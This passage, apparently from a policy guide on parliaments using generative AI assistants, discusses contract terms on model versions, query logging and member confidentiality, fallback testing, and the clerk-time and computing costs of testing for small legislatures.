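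A parliament's contract should fix the model version and require notice of any replacement, so that the parliament can retest in time. The same applies to AI features added to ordinary office software. IPU's *Introducing AI applications* recommends assessing these features regularly and using user feedback to guide later purchases.

Detailed logs help clerks correct errors but put members' confidentiality at risk. To investigate a wrong answer, a clerk needs the exact question and the passages the assistant used. To warn the people who received it, the clerk also needs their names. A complete log would therefore record every member's procedural plans, which party managers or journalists would be eager to see.

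One solution is to store questions without names, delete them after a fixed period, and let members release their own record when they report an error. Clerks could then publish corrections for everybody instead of tracing individuals, although removing names will not always hide who asked. The parliament should also establish whether freedom-of-information law covers the logs. ICCL obtained the European Parliament's test results through a request for documents, which helped public scrutiny, but such requests should not expose a member's unfinished amendment.

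The fallback needs testing too. A clerk's office could turn the assistant off without warning one morning a month and check whether staff can still log in to any older search tool kept as a backup, find the text in force and brief the chair.

### Costs for small legislatures

These controls cost nearly as much in a small parliament as in a large one. The computing may be cheap. Davies gives a charge of £0.01 per prompt for Copilot agents, which can run many prompts to complete one task. At 20 prompts per question, 1,000 questions a year would cost £200. She warns that such charges add up quickly. Because of cost and complexity, Parliament did not launch an agent that sorted an MP's email. It is rebuilding the agent with a simpler automation tool at a fraction of the monthly cost.

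Clerks' time is likely to cost far more. Suppose two clerks each spend half an hour on every one of 200 test questions, which takes 200 hours in total. If the model changes three times in a year and marking each answer takes five minutes, retesting adds 50 hours. Divided among 40 clerks, the 250 hours come to just over six hours each. In an office with two clerks, they come to 125 hours each, or over three working weeks, and both clerks still have to staff every sitting.

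In a small office, one clerk may have to choose the sources, write the test and review the answers, so a mistaken belief about a rule could go uncorrected at every stage. A retired clerk or a colleague from a similar parliament could mark a sample of the answers. Parliaments could share software and the general form of test questions, but each would have to write its own answers, because chambers with similar standing orders may interpret them differently.

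Parliaments can use the template for a generative AI policy in the IPU's list of resources. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* also suggests extending the remit of an existing data committee, which would spare a small chamber from setting up a new one.

The safe option that takes the least work may be a search tool that returns only the original text of public standing orders and rulings, and keeps no record of who asked. It needs a dated corpus and someone responsible for it, but far less testing than an assistant that writes answers. Members would have to ask a clerk what the text means, but this is a small burden in a chamber of twenty or thirty members. If the parliament later wants the tool to write answers, the clerk will already have a list of sources and some idea of which searches fail.
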